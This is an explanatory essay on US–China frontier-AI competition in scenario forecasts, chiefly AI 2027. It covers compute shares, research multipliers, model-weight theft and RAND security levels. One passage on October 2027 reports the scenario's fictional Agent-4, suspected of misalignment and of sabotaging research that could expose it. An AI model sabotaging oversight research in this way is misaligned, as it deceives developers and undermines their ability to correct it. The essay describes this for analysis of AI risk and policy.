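# US–China competition over frontier AI in scenario forecasts: theft, catch-up and the pressure to accelerate

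## What are these scenarios, and what terms do they use?

Companies in the United States and China compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Since 2024 several groups have published scenario forecasts of how that competition could go over the next few years. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step description of one way the future could go, written out in full to make its assumptions explicit. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In it, a Chinese programme trails the American leader by a few months, steals the leader's best model, and stays close enough that American decision-makers hesitate to slow down when their own AI starts to look dangerous.

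### One path, in full

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim, such as a 40% chance that some event happens before 2028. A scenario forecast describes one course of events from start to finish, and the whole story is improbable even when every step is likely. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With thirty steps, it is about one in a thousand. A wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence about the rest of a scenario, and people tend to believe a vivid, coherent story as a whole more than they should.

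In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to dispute. On the most important points, such as whether the AI turns out misaligned and how involved the government gets, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. For smaller details, it had to choose among many unlikely options. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI ends up with in the story.

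He also warned of the opposite mistake, which is to leave out unlikely events altogether. If some kind of upheaval has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, an author who always writes the most likely next month will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. The resulting story is unrealistically calm. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few strange events.

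*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy but calls its scenario one of many possible futures. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. It warns that its forecast is much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, because from 2027 on the story depends on AI speeding up AI research. It says events in this later period could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than depicted.

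Other scenarios are not meant as predictions. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, builds five scenarios from two main variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. Each scenario has two endings, so that policymakers can test a policy against all ten. Readers can't score these scenarios against events as they can *AI 2027*, but they are also less likely to mistake any one ending for a prediction.

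### Four works and what their authors want

The earliest of the main works is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It is an argument more than a story, and it argues that the United States must win. Aschenbrenner has since run an investment fund that bets on the advances he predicted, so both his money and his reputation are at stake.

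*AI 2027* followed in April 2025 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by Kokotajlo, who also came from OpenAI. The group has no model to sell, but it does have a cause, since its members think the present course is very dangerous. Lifland told AXRP that they chose the scenario form partly because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. The scenario reached a wide audience, which included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look*.

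In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *2028*, which describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the US has tightened its limits on China's access to American chips and models, and democracies lead in AI. In the other, it has not, and Chinese companies have caught up. Both scenarios assume that transformative AI arrives by 2028, and Anthropic gives no probability for either. Anthropic trains and sells frontier models, and it uses the scenarios to argue for policies that would hold back its Chinese rivals. That is a reason to check its claims about China against other sources, but not to think them false.

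The most recent work is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 and presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, so the group now has a public position on how governments should respond to what it forecasts.

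### The vocabulary of the race

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. In *AI 2027*, the leading American developer is a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose successive models are Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. OpenBrain's weights fill a file of several terabytes on a guarded server, so a thief has to move all that data without getting caught.

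Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. They are often short enough to tell someone, so an employee who leaves a company can take them along. In one of CFG's scenarios, a fictional company makes a breakthrough, rival firms hire away its researchers and learn how it was done, and four months later a competitor has a comparable model.

A third way to benefit from another company's work is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do this openly with their own models, for instance to make a version small enough for a phone. A competitor can do it without the weights or the secrets, by sending a very large number of questions to the other company's model and training on the answers.

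Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run them and do experiments. It can be measured in arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and it gives OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 fifty times as many. American and allied export controls target compute by limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Compute also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, since each running copy of a model needs chips.

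The whole timeline of *AI 2027* depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. In the scenario's early 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so one week of work with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers the complete research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so this is a stronger claim than that researchers write code 1.5 times as fast. It leaves out gains from adding compute. *AI 2027* estimates that about half of current AI progress comes from improved algorithms, so if the other half continues as before, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the total pace by only about a quarter.

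The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human research, and high values need not last. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human research would have run into diminishing returns after five or ten halvings, the AI would run into them after roughly 18 to 36 days. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast as a result, could therefore be both dramatic and brief.

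In these scenarios, a lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, so it can do in December roughly what OpenBrain could do in June. The same number of months can mean very different gaps in ability. If the leader's multiplier is 3, it does six months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in two months. Similarly, according to *AI 2027*'s summary, the public already sees new capabilities months late, and a delay of a few months becomes a huge gap once AI automates the research.

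The remaining terms concern safety. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. For example, training meant to make a model honest might only teach it to look honest where someone can check. Security levels are a scale, developed by the American research institute RAND, of the attackers a developer can withstand, from amateurs (SL1) to the top operations of the most capable states (SL5). OpenBrain starts 2026 at SL2, which leaves it vulnerable to organised criminals and foreign intelligence services. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it, for example by having inspectors count the chips in a datacentre.

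### How the dates have moved

The year in *AI 2027*'s title was the authors' single most likely year for superhuman AI, but their medians (the dates by which each saw an even chance) were later. At the launch, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, faster than about four in five of the futures they thought possible.

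The forecast dates then moved later, but during 2026 they moved earlier again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first year of the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

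The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, so the shift since April is larger than the difference in dates. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

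Their main reason was a report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times (two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74), which they place five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

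The forecasters' record over the autumn suggests some caution about the new date. In August, AI Futures Project was reassured that three methods of extrapolation had given nearly the same answer. Less than three months later, METR produced an estimate that even the group's most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4%. The forecasters say that their model was wrong and that they published in a hurry.

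The evidence is also hard to inspect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that OpenAI, in a study with richer data and a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace of its own progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Ramez Naam, likewise argues that the length of real research tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the curve in *AI 2027* implies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the move to earlier dates is in the right direction, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This evidence makes 2027 a serious possibility, but it is too early to treat it as the expected date.

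Since August, AI Futures Project has stated that the forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, that won't show whether the forecast was right.

The date matters less to US–China competition than the revisions might suggest. *AI 2027*'s summary says that as superintelligence approaches, a rival only a few months behind pushes the leader to go on despite warning signs. That could be true in 2027 or in 2035, so a later date does not by itself refute it, and November's earlier dates do not confirm it. Evidence against it would include a rival that was years behind, or leaders who slowed down despite a close rival. Dates do matter indirectly, because each extra year gives developers time to improve their security, China time to build chips, and the two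 governments time to negotiate. Any of these could change how close the race is as superintelligence approaches.

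## How does AI 2027 model the race between the United States and China?

In *AI 2027*, China begins the race short of chips. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, which comes from smuggled chips, older chips bought legally, and domestic chips about three years behind the best that Taiwan produces for American companies. DeepCent, China's strongest developer, is about six months behind OpenBrain.

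The notes to *AI 2027* count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. In the scenario, China has 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, 800,000 are Huawei chips, 450,000 are smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 are legal imports.

There is less evidence for the six-month lag. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out in December, so the gap appears to be one month. AI 2027 estimates that the real gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and must have had something comparable to R1 well before the release. This correction is reasonable, but it starts from a single pair of models.

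### One programme, one site

In mid-2026 China's leader, who had preferred factories to software companies, commits the country to catching up. The government nationalises AI research and makes the companies share their ideas. By the end of the year they also share model weights and split up the work, so that one datacentre might train a new model while another runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

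The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge datacentre and guarded offices and housing for the researchers. More than 80% of the country's new AI chips go there. The zone holds 40% of China's AI compute by February 2027 and 60% by August. Much of the rest sits in small, scattered clusters or runs services such as social networks.

In AI 2027, pooling China's chips matters more than adding to them. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, expects China's share of world compute to stay at about 12% or 13% through 2027. The world's total grows tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027, so China needs many new chips just to keep its share. But the part China uses to develop the most capable AI rises from 2% of world compute to 12%, because it devotes 90% of its chips to that purpose instead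 of 40%.

Those starting figures are inconsistent. Forty percent of 13% is about 5%, and elsewhere Dean assumes that only 20% of Chinese compute went to such work in late 2024, which gives about 3%. Centralisation therefore multiplies the compute behind China's frontier effort by between two and six, depending on which figure is right.

The change is larger still for a single developer. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, success in AI depends on how much compute one project controls, and DeepSeek alone had barely 1% of the world's total. It gives China 15% of world compute, slightly more than the supplement does, and assigns 10 of those percentage points to the national project. It forecasts 15–20% for the leading American company. American companies have far more compute between them, but they compete with one another, so OpenBrain can't use most of it.

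### Stealing now or waiting

In AI 2027, China would need years to get better chips, but it could get a better model sooner if its intelligence agencies can steal one. They constantly collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but model weights are harder to get. The agencies think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain may by then protect too well for them to steal.

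*AI 2027* does not settle whether China should steal Agent-1 or wait for Agent-2, but its multipliers allow a rough comparison. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, gives DeepCent's own models a multiplier of 1.5 in December 2026. By about then, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic research. If it did the same for DeepCent, stealing it would raise DeepCent's multiplier from 1.5 to 2, an improvement of a third. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, so stealing it would raise the multiplier from 1.5 to 3, doubling DeepCent's speed. DeepCent would gain somewhat less than this from either model because it has fewer chips for running copies and testing their ideas. Even so, waiting a few months would make the gain from theft about three times as large.

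Waiting to steal a model is also risky. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 too, but fails because it waited too long and had not placed its spies well. China has had spies inside OpenBrain for years, and some of them know what Agent-2 can do, which has not been made public.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its skill at hacking. The President's advisers talk him out of nationalising the company, and he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. China steals Agent-2's weights before the new terms can help. Its hackers use an insider's credentials to copy the model in pieces from many servers at once, in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer, and the White House soon knows that a foreign state was behind it.

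The United States responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes most of its datacentres' outside connections. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do no serious immediate damage because the Tianwan site has no connection to outside networks. China built the site to pool its chips, but it also protects what China has stolen. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

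DeepCent can't make full use of the stolen Agent-2 right away. Its chips are weaker on average and come from several makers, which makes them hard to link together, and its software is slower and fails more often. Fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 is good at. After about a month, DeepCent uses its hardware almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

### From near parity to two months behind

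The theft briefly brings China close to closing the gap. The table shows Dean's multipliers for the two projects. The December 2027 figures are from the branch of the story in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's divided by DeepCent's | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

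In the scenario, DeepCent's research runs at 80% of OpenBrain's speed by April 2027. DeepCent then falls further behind, because OpenBrain has about twice as much compute to test new ideas and has moved on to Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. The number of chips matters more as AI takes over the research. In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress. This is because coding is only one part of the research, and experiments still need chips and time. *AI 2027* calls the fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess", and the later multipliers are even more speculative.

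In AI 2027's scenario, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, including 20% at OpenBrain, the leading American company. China has 10%. In the main text, DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, uses almost all of China's compute, but the figures in the notes put its share at about 75%, which would be 7.5% of the world's total. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Using AI speeds up its AI research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain.

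China also loses its best source of help in August, when American wiretaps expose its last spy at OpenBrain. Through the spring and early summer, the spy had passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent then has to train its own models, and the United States tightens export controls again.

### How a two-month lead can hide years of research

A two-month lead is large when AI speeds up research this much. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain does as much algorithmic research in two months as human researchers would do in 2 × 25 = 50 months, or a little over four years. DeepCent, at a multiplier of 10, does 2 × 10 = 20 months' worth in the same time. It would need 50 ÷ 10 = 5 months to do the full 50 months' worth, and OpenBrain would do another 125 months' worth in those five months.

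"Two months behind" can mean either that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two months ago, or that DeepCent will reach OpenBrain's present level in two months. These are the same only if both projects move at the same speed. If OpenBrain's multiplier stays at 25 and DeepCent's at 10, a DeepCent that has just reached OpenBrain's level of two months ago needs another five months to reach OpenBrain's present level.

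But the multipliers in the scenario keep rising, which changes the result. OpenBrain's was only 10 in June. If it rose smoothly to 25 by August, OpenBrain did about 33 months' worth of research in those two months, so the gap is about 33 months rather than 50. DeepCent's multiplier rises too, from 10 in August to 200 in December. If that rise is smooth, DeepCent needs about seven weeks to do 33 months' worth of research and about nine weeks to do 50. So "two months behind" is roughly right in either sense.

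If OpenBrain's multiplier also rises smoothly to its December value, the company does about 144 months of human research between August and October, while DeepCent does about 46. The gap between them grows from 33 months of research to about 130, or nearly eleven years. But because DeepCent is also speeding up, it is still less than two calendar months from OpenBrain's current level.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind and OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5, so the gap is equivalent to about nine months of human research. By August 2027, the lead has shrunk to two months, but the gap in human research has nearly quadrupled.

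Dean estimates that in August, OpenBrain's AI can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people 400 hours, while DeepCent's AI can do half of those that would take the team 100 hours. By December, if the race continues, the estimates rise to 200,000 hours for OpenBrain and 4,000 hours for DeepCent.

OpenBrain's lead of about two months worries both American and Chinese leaders. The White House fears that DeepCent would catch up in that time if OpenBrain stopped work. If OpenBrain continues, its advantage in anything that depends on AI grows every week, which worries Beijing. In August, Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips, while others want to try again to steal the weights. China also has reason to want an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

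The arithmetic measures research effort rather than capability, and with diminishing returns, fifty months of human research could add much less capability than it sounds. In September, Agent-4 raises OpenBrain's multiplier to about 50, and the company makes a year's worth of progress every week and will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design. A leader that reaches such a limit slows down while its rival keeps advancing, so a lead of several years of research could close quickly, though the scenario assumes that OpenBrain keeps finding new designs.

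This calculation also leaves out the gains from added compute. If those gains account for half of progress, OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 makes its overall progress about 13 times as fast, and DeepCent's multiplier of 10 makes its overall progress about 5.5 times as fast. OpenBrain's two months would then equal about 26 months of ordinary progress instead of 50. At a constant pace, DeepCent would need nearly five months to cover them, almost as long as when compute is left out.

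Finally, the calculation assumes that DeepCent has to redo all of OpenBrain's research. A follower can skip the failures if it learns which ideas worked, and DeepCent has a spy who can tell it this until August. This would shorten the time DeepCent needs, but the scenario doesn't show by how much.

### The decision in October 2027

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and may be sabotaging research that could expose it. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage OpenBrain.

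The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The safety team had already proposed going back to Agent-3 and using it to design a system that people can understand and trust, even if it is less capable. Other researchers and executives reply that the case against Agent-4 is unproven and that DeepCent is still just two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government can cripple the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed. At this point the scenario splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending.

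### Which assumption matters most

The size of the US lead that the committee considers depends on four assumptions: how far behind China starts, how much compute it has, whether it pools that compute, and whether it steals Agent-2. Changing one assumption at a time shows roughly how much each matters.

China's starting lag is important only if China has to catch up without stealing Agent-2. If DeepCent had been a year behind in mid-2026 instead of six months, the theft would still have given it Agent-2 in February 2027 and closed most of the gap, though its engineers might have taken longer to get the model running.

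Compute has a larger effect, because it determines what happens after the theft. If DeepCent had as many chips as OpenBrain, it might have stayed close to its April parity, and the committee would have had almost no lead to give up. The White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take datacentres from OpenBrain's domestic competitors. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, or five times China's share. It is hard to say how many months this would add to the lead, since the August figures don't separate the effect of chips from the effect of better models.

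The Chinese share is also disputed. One critic complains in a forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, that the compute supplement almost completely ignores Chinese chip production. The critic thinks Huawei's systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years, leaving cost aside. The complaint is partly fair, since Dean bases his forecast of world production on TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, and considers Chinese factories only when he divides up the total. But the scenario counts Huawei's chips, which make up more than half of what China adds in the year to mid-2026. Other evidence suggests that 12% is too high. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Dean also counts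 chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore that he thinks Chinese companies use.

If China had not centralised its compute, stealing Agent-2 would have helped it much less, and it could still have fallen far behind by the summer. A Chinese company with 1% of the world's compute could have run the stolen model, but OpenBrain would have had about twenty times its capacity for running copies and testing their ideas, instead of twice. The Chinese company's servers would probably also have been easier targets for the American cyberattacks.

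The theft makes the most difference to the October decision. If OpenBrain had stopped it and DeepCent had stayed six months behind, DeepCent would have been in October where OpenBrain was in April, with a multiplier of about 5 and an AI that had only just overtaken human coders. With half of OpenBrain's compute, it would more likely have been further back, unless leaked secrets made up for the difference. No one on the committee could have argued that China was "just two months behind." *AI 2027* also treats the theft, in its list of lessons, as worsening the pressure to compete by cutting the American lead.

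The timing of the theft also matters. In February 2027, DeepCent's six-month lag corresponded to roughly a year of human research, because AI had been roughly doubling OpenBrain's pace. The theft closed that gap and gave China a model that could triple the pace of research, just before OpenBrain's own pace began to climb steeply. If China had stolen Agent-1 in mid-2026 instead, OpenBrain would have tightened its security half a year earlier, and DeepCent would probably have had to compete against Agent-3 with models it had built itself.

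## How likely is theft of a leading model, and what would the thief gain?

In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 is the main reason OpenBrain's lead has shrunk to two months by the time it has to decide whether to slow down. Whether a real intelligence agency would steal a leading model depends on how well American companies protect their models and whether a stolen one would be worth the risk.

### RAND's five levels

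RAND set out the security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and the US government. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind one operation. Each security level corresponds to the strongest class that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
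|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

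The figures describe outside attackers. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill but already has access. RAND puts insiders at level 3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate.

The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, as it does from SL2 to SL3. RAND says that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable with existing technology. It would require keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. RAND also thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, which is a problem for companies that earn their money by serving models online.

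The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The requirements for the higher levels are therefore based on informed opinion, and a company that met every requirement for SL5 could still have its weights stolen.

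### Protecting weights and protecting secrets

Dean's *Security Forecast* keeps RAND's classes of attacker but rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that class from stealing its best model in under two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte (less than a page of text) of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month.

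| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Dean expects American companies to stay at level 2 for weights through 2025 because they gain more from giving employees broad access to the models than from restricting it. That changes in 2026, when the models begin to speed up AI research and the lead over China becomes more valuable. After the theft, the government helps OpenBrain go from level 3 to level 5 in about a year.

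Given these ratings, the theft of Agent-2 is unsurprising. In February 2027 OpenBrain can defend its weights against criminals and ordinary insiders, but the attacker is a leading state that has made the operation a priority. Even a company whose security level matched its attackers would not be safe for long. If it had a 95% chance of defeating each attempt, and attempts succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten succeeded.

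In the table, OpenBrain's secrets are at security level 5 in December 2027, but Dean writes that they reach it in 2028, after another three to six months of work. Either way, its secrets have a lower security level than its weights for most of the story.

Secrets are easier to steal than weights, partly because they are smaller. Dean says that a thief has to move about a million times less data to take them, though his own figures of 1 kilobyte for the secrets and 2 terabytes for the weights give a ratio of two billion. More people also have access to the secrets. About 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its research ideas in late 2024, and Dean expects 2,000 by the end of 2026. Many of them could probably reproduce important ideas from memory.

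*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on a workshop with 20 experts, reaches a similar conclusion. The participants worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident. Being valuable also doesn't make an idea much harder to steal. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation.

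Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up the research so that as few people as possible know all of it. At the highest level, this could involve isolated buildings, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, much like China's zone at Tianwan in the scenario. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict compartments slow them down. A company with a rival close behind would have to give up some speed now to protect its lead later.

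OpenBrain cuts the number of employees with access to recent secrets from 2,000 to 300 by April 2027 and to 100 by December. It loses little research capacity because AI takes over the research. A company that still relied on its human researchers would lose much of its capacity if it made the same cuts.

### What the polls support

Dean based some of his estimates on two polls of security professionals. Twenty-seven people answered the first at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and 21 of them (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

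The 78% is the share of participants who thought a theft was likely, not the probability they gave it. People who attend a workshop on AI security may also worry about theft more than most.

The question was also much broader than the event in *AI 2027*, since it covered any state, any American company and about five years. If the chance of such a theft from 2025 through 2029 is 75% and the risk is constant, the chance in any one quarter is about 7%. A theft by China of the leading company's best model in the first quarter of 2027 would be less likely still. The poll supports the general idea that a state will steal a frontier model much more than it supports the date in the story.

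In the same group of 27, 63% thought that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. 56% disagreed that the government could get a developer to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

The second poll, in January 2025, asked 10 people for probabilities:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
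| At least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government project | 51% |
| The same for a Chinese government project | 32% |
| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, the US government finds out within a month | 46.9% |
| The Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% |

Stargate is OpenAI's project to build very large datacentres. There were only ten respondents, so the decimals mean little. If the figures are averages, one person changing an answer from 20% to 80% would move the result by six percentage points.

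*AI 2027* answers "yes" to the last two questions. The White House soon learns of the theft, and OpenBrain's weights reach level 5 at the end of 2027. If the two events are independent, the poll implies a joint probability of 0.469 × 0.415, or about 19%. They are probably not independent, since a government that watches closely enough to discover a theft is also more likely to insist on better security. That would raise the joint probability, but it can't exceed 41.5%, the lower of the two.

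Dean knowingly set his estimates above the poll's. He argues that AI advances faster in the scenario than his respondents expected and that the government gets more involved. That is a fair reason for raising them, though it makes the security forecast depend on the rest of the story. Both estimates also favor the United States. If the government had taken a year to notice the theft, or if OpenBrain had stayed at security level 3, China could have kept stealing and the American lead might have been shorter than two months.

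If 200 researchers are equally likely to be compromised, independently of one another, the 51% chance of at least one spy implies that each has about a 1 in 280 chance of being one. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy among 100 researchers would still be 30%. In the scenario, OpenBrain has no spies left in December, which is the more likely outcome, but nobody in the company could count on it.

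Dean starts from a higher rate than the poll implies. He assumes that about 0.5% of employees with access were compromised in 2024, which he says is roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. He assumes the rate rises to 1%, or 20 people, by the end of 2026. At 1%, the chance of at least one spy among 200 researchers would be 87%. Dean assumes that stricter controls lower the rate in 2027, but the poll asked about researchers whom the government had already selected to avoid spies.

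### What a stolen model is worth

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which for GPT-4 was reportedly $78 million, according to RAND. Running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes). The thief would still need chips and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and the weights file might reveal it.

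In *AI 2027*, the immediate benefit of the theft is faster research. Agent-2 could raise DeepCent's research multiplier from 1.5 to at most 3, or somewhat less because DeepCent is short of chips. Each month of using the model would then yield as much as an extra month and a half of human research.

The stolen model also loses value as OpenBrain improves its own. Its multiplier of 3 matches OpenBrain's in January 2027, but is 60% of OpenBrain's by April and 12% by August. DeepCent does better in the story, with multipliers of 4 in April and 10 in August, because it builds on Agent-2 instead of just using it.

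A thief that wants to build its own models needs to know how to train them, so algorithmic secrets are worth more to it than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a weights file lets the thief use one model immediately, while a better training method can improve every model it builds afterwards. But the method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A small criminal group could do more with the weights, while a national programme like DeepCent can use both.

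Their figures also give a rough idea of how many chips better algorithms can replace. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with half as many chips as its rival could train an equally good model if its algorithms were eight months ahead. Stealing secrets can't give DeepCent such a lead, because OpenBrain has the same algorithms. At best, DeepCent would match OpenBrain's algorithms and still have fewer chips.

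The theft of Agent-2 has a large effect in the scenario because China's spies are still passing on secrets and China has already gathered enough chips in one place to use both the model and the secrets. A country that stole the model without those secrets and chips would have a strong model for a few months and then fall behind again.

### Would China steal a second model?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and Agent-4 before its security reaches level 5, and China steals neither. One reader who had commented on a draft later argued in an online discussion that a second theft was likely. To prevent theft, the scenario relies on limits on how much data can leave OpenBrain's datacentres, which work best when the model is very large. The reader had come to expect smaller models that gain more of their ability in the later stages of training. Dean's figures also show the frontier model shrinking,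 from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December.

A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The team decided on a single theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another attempt much harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind, so stealing a second model would not be worth the much higher cost.

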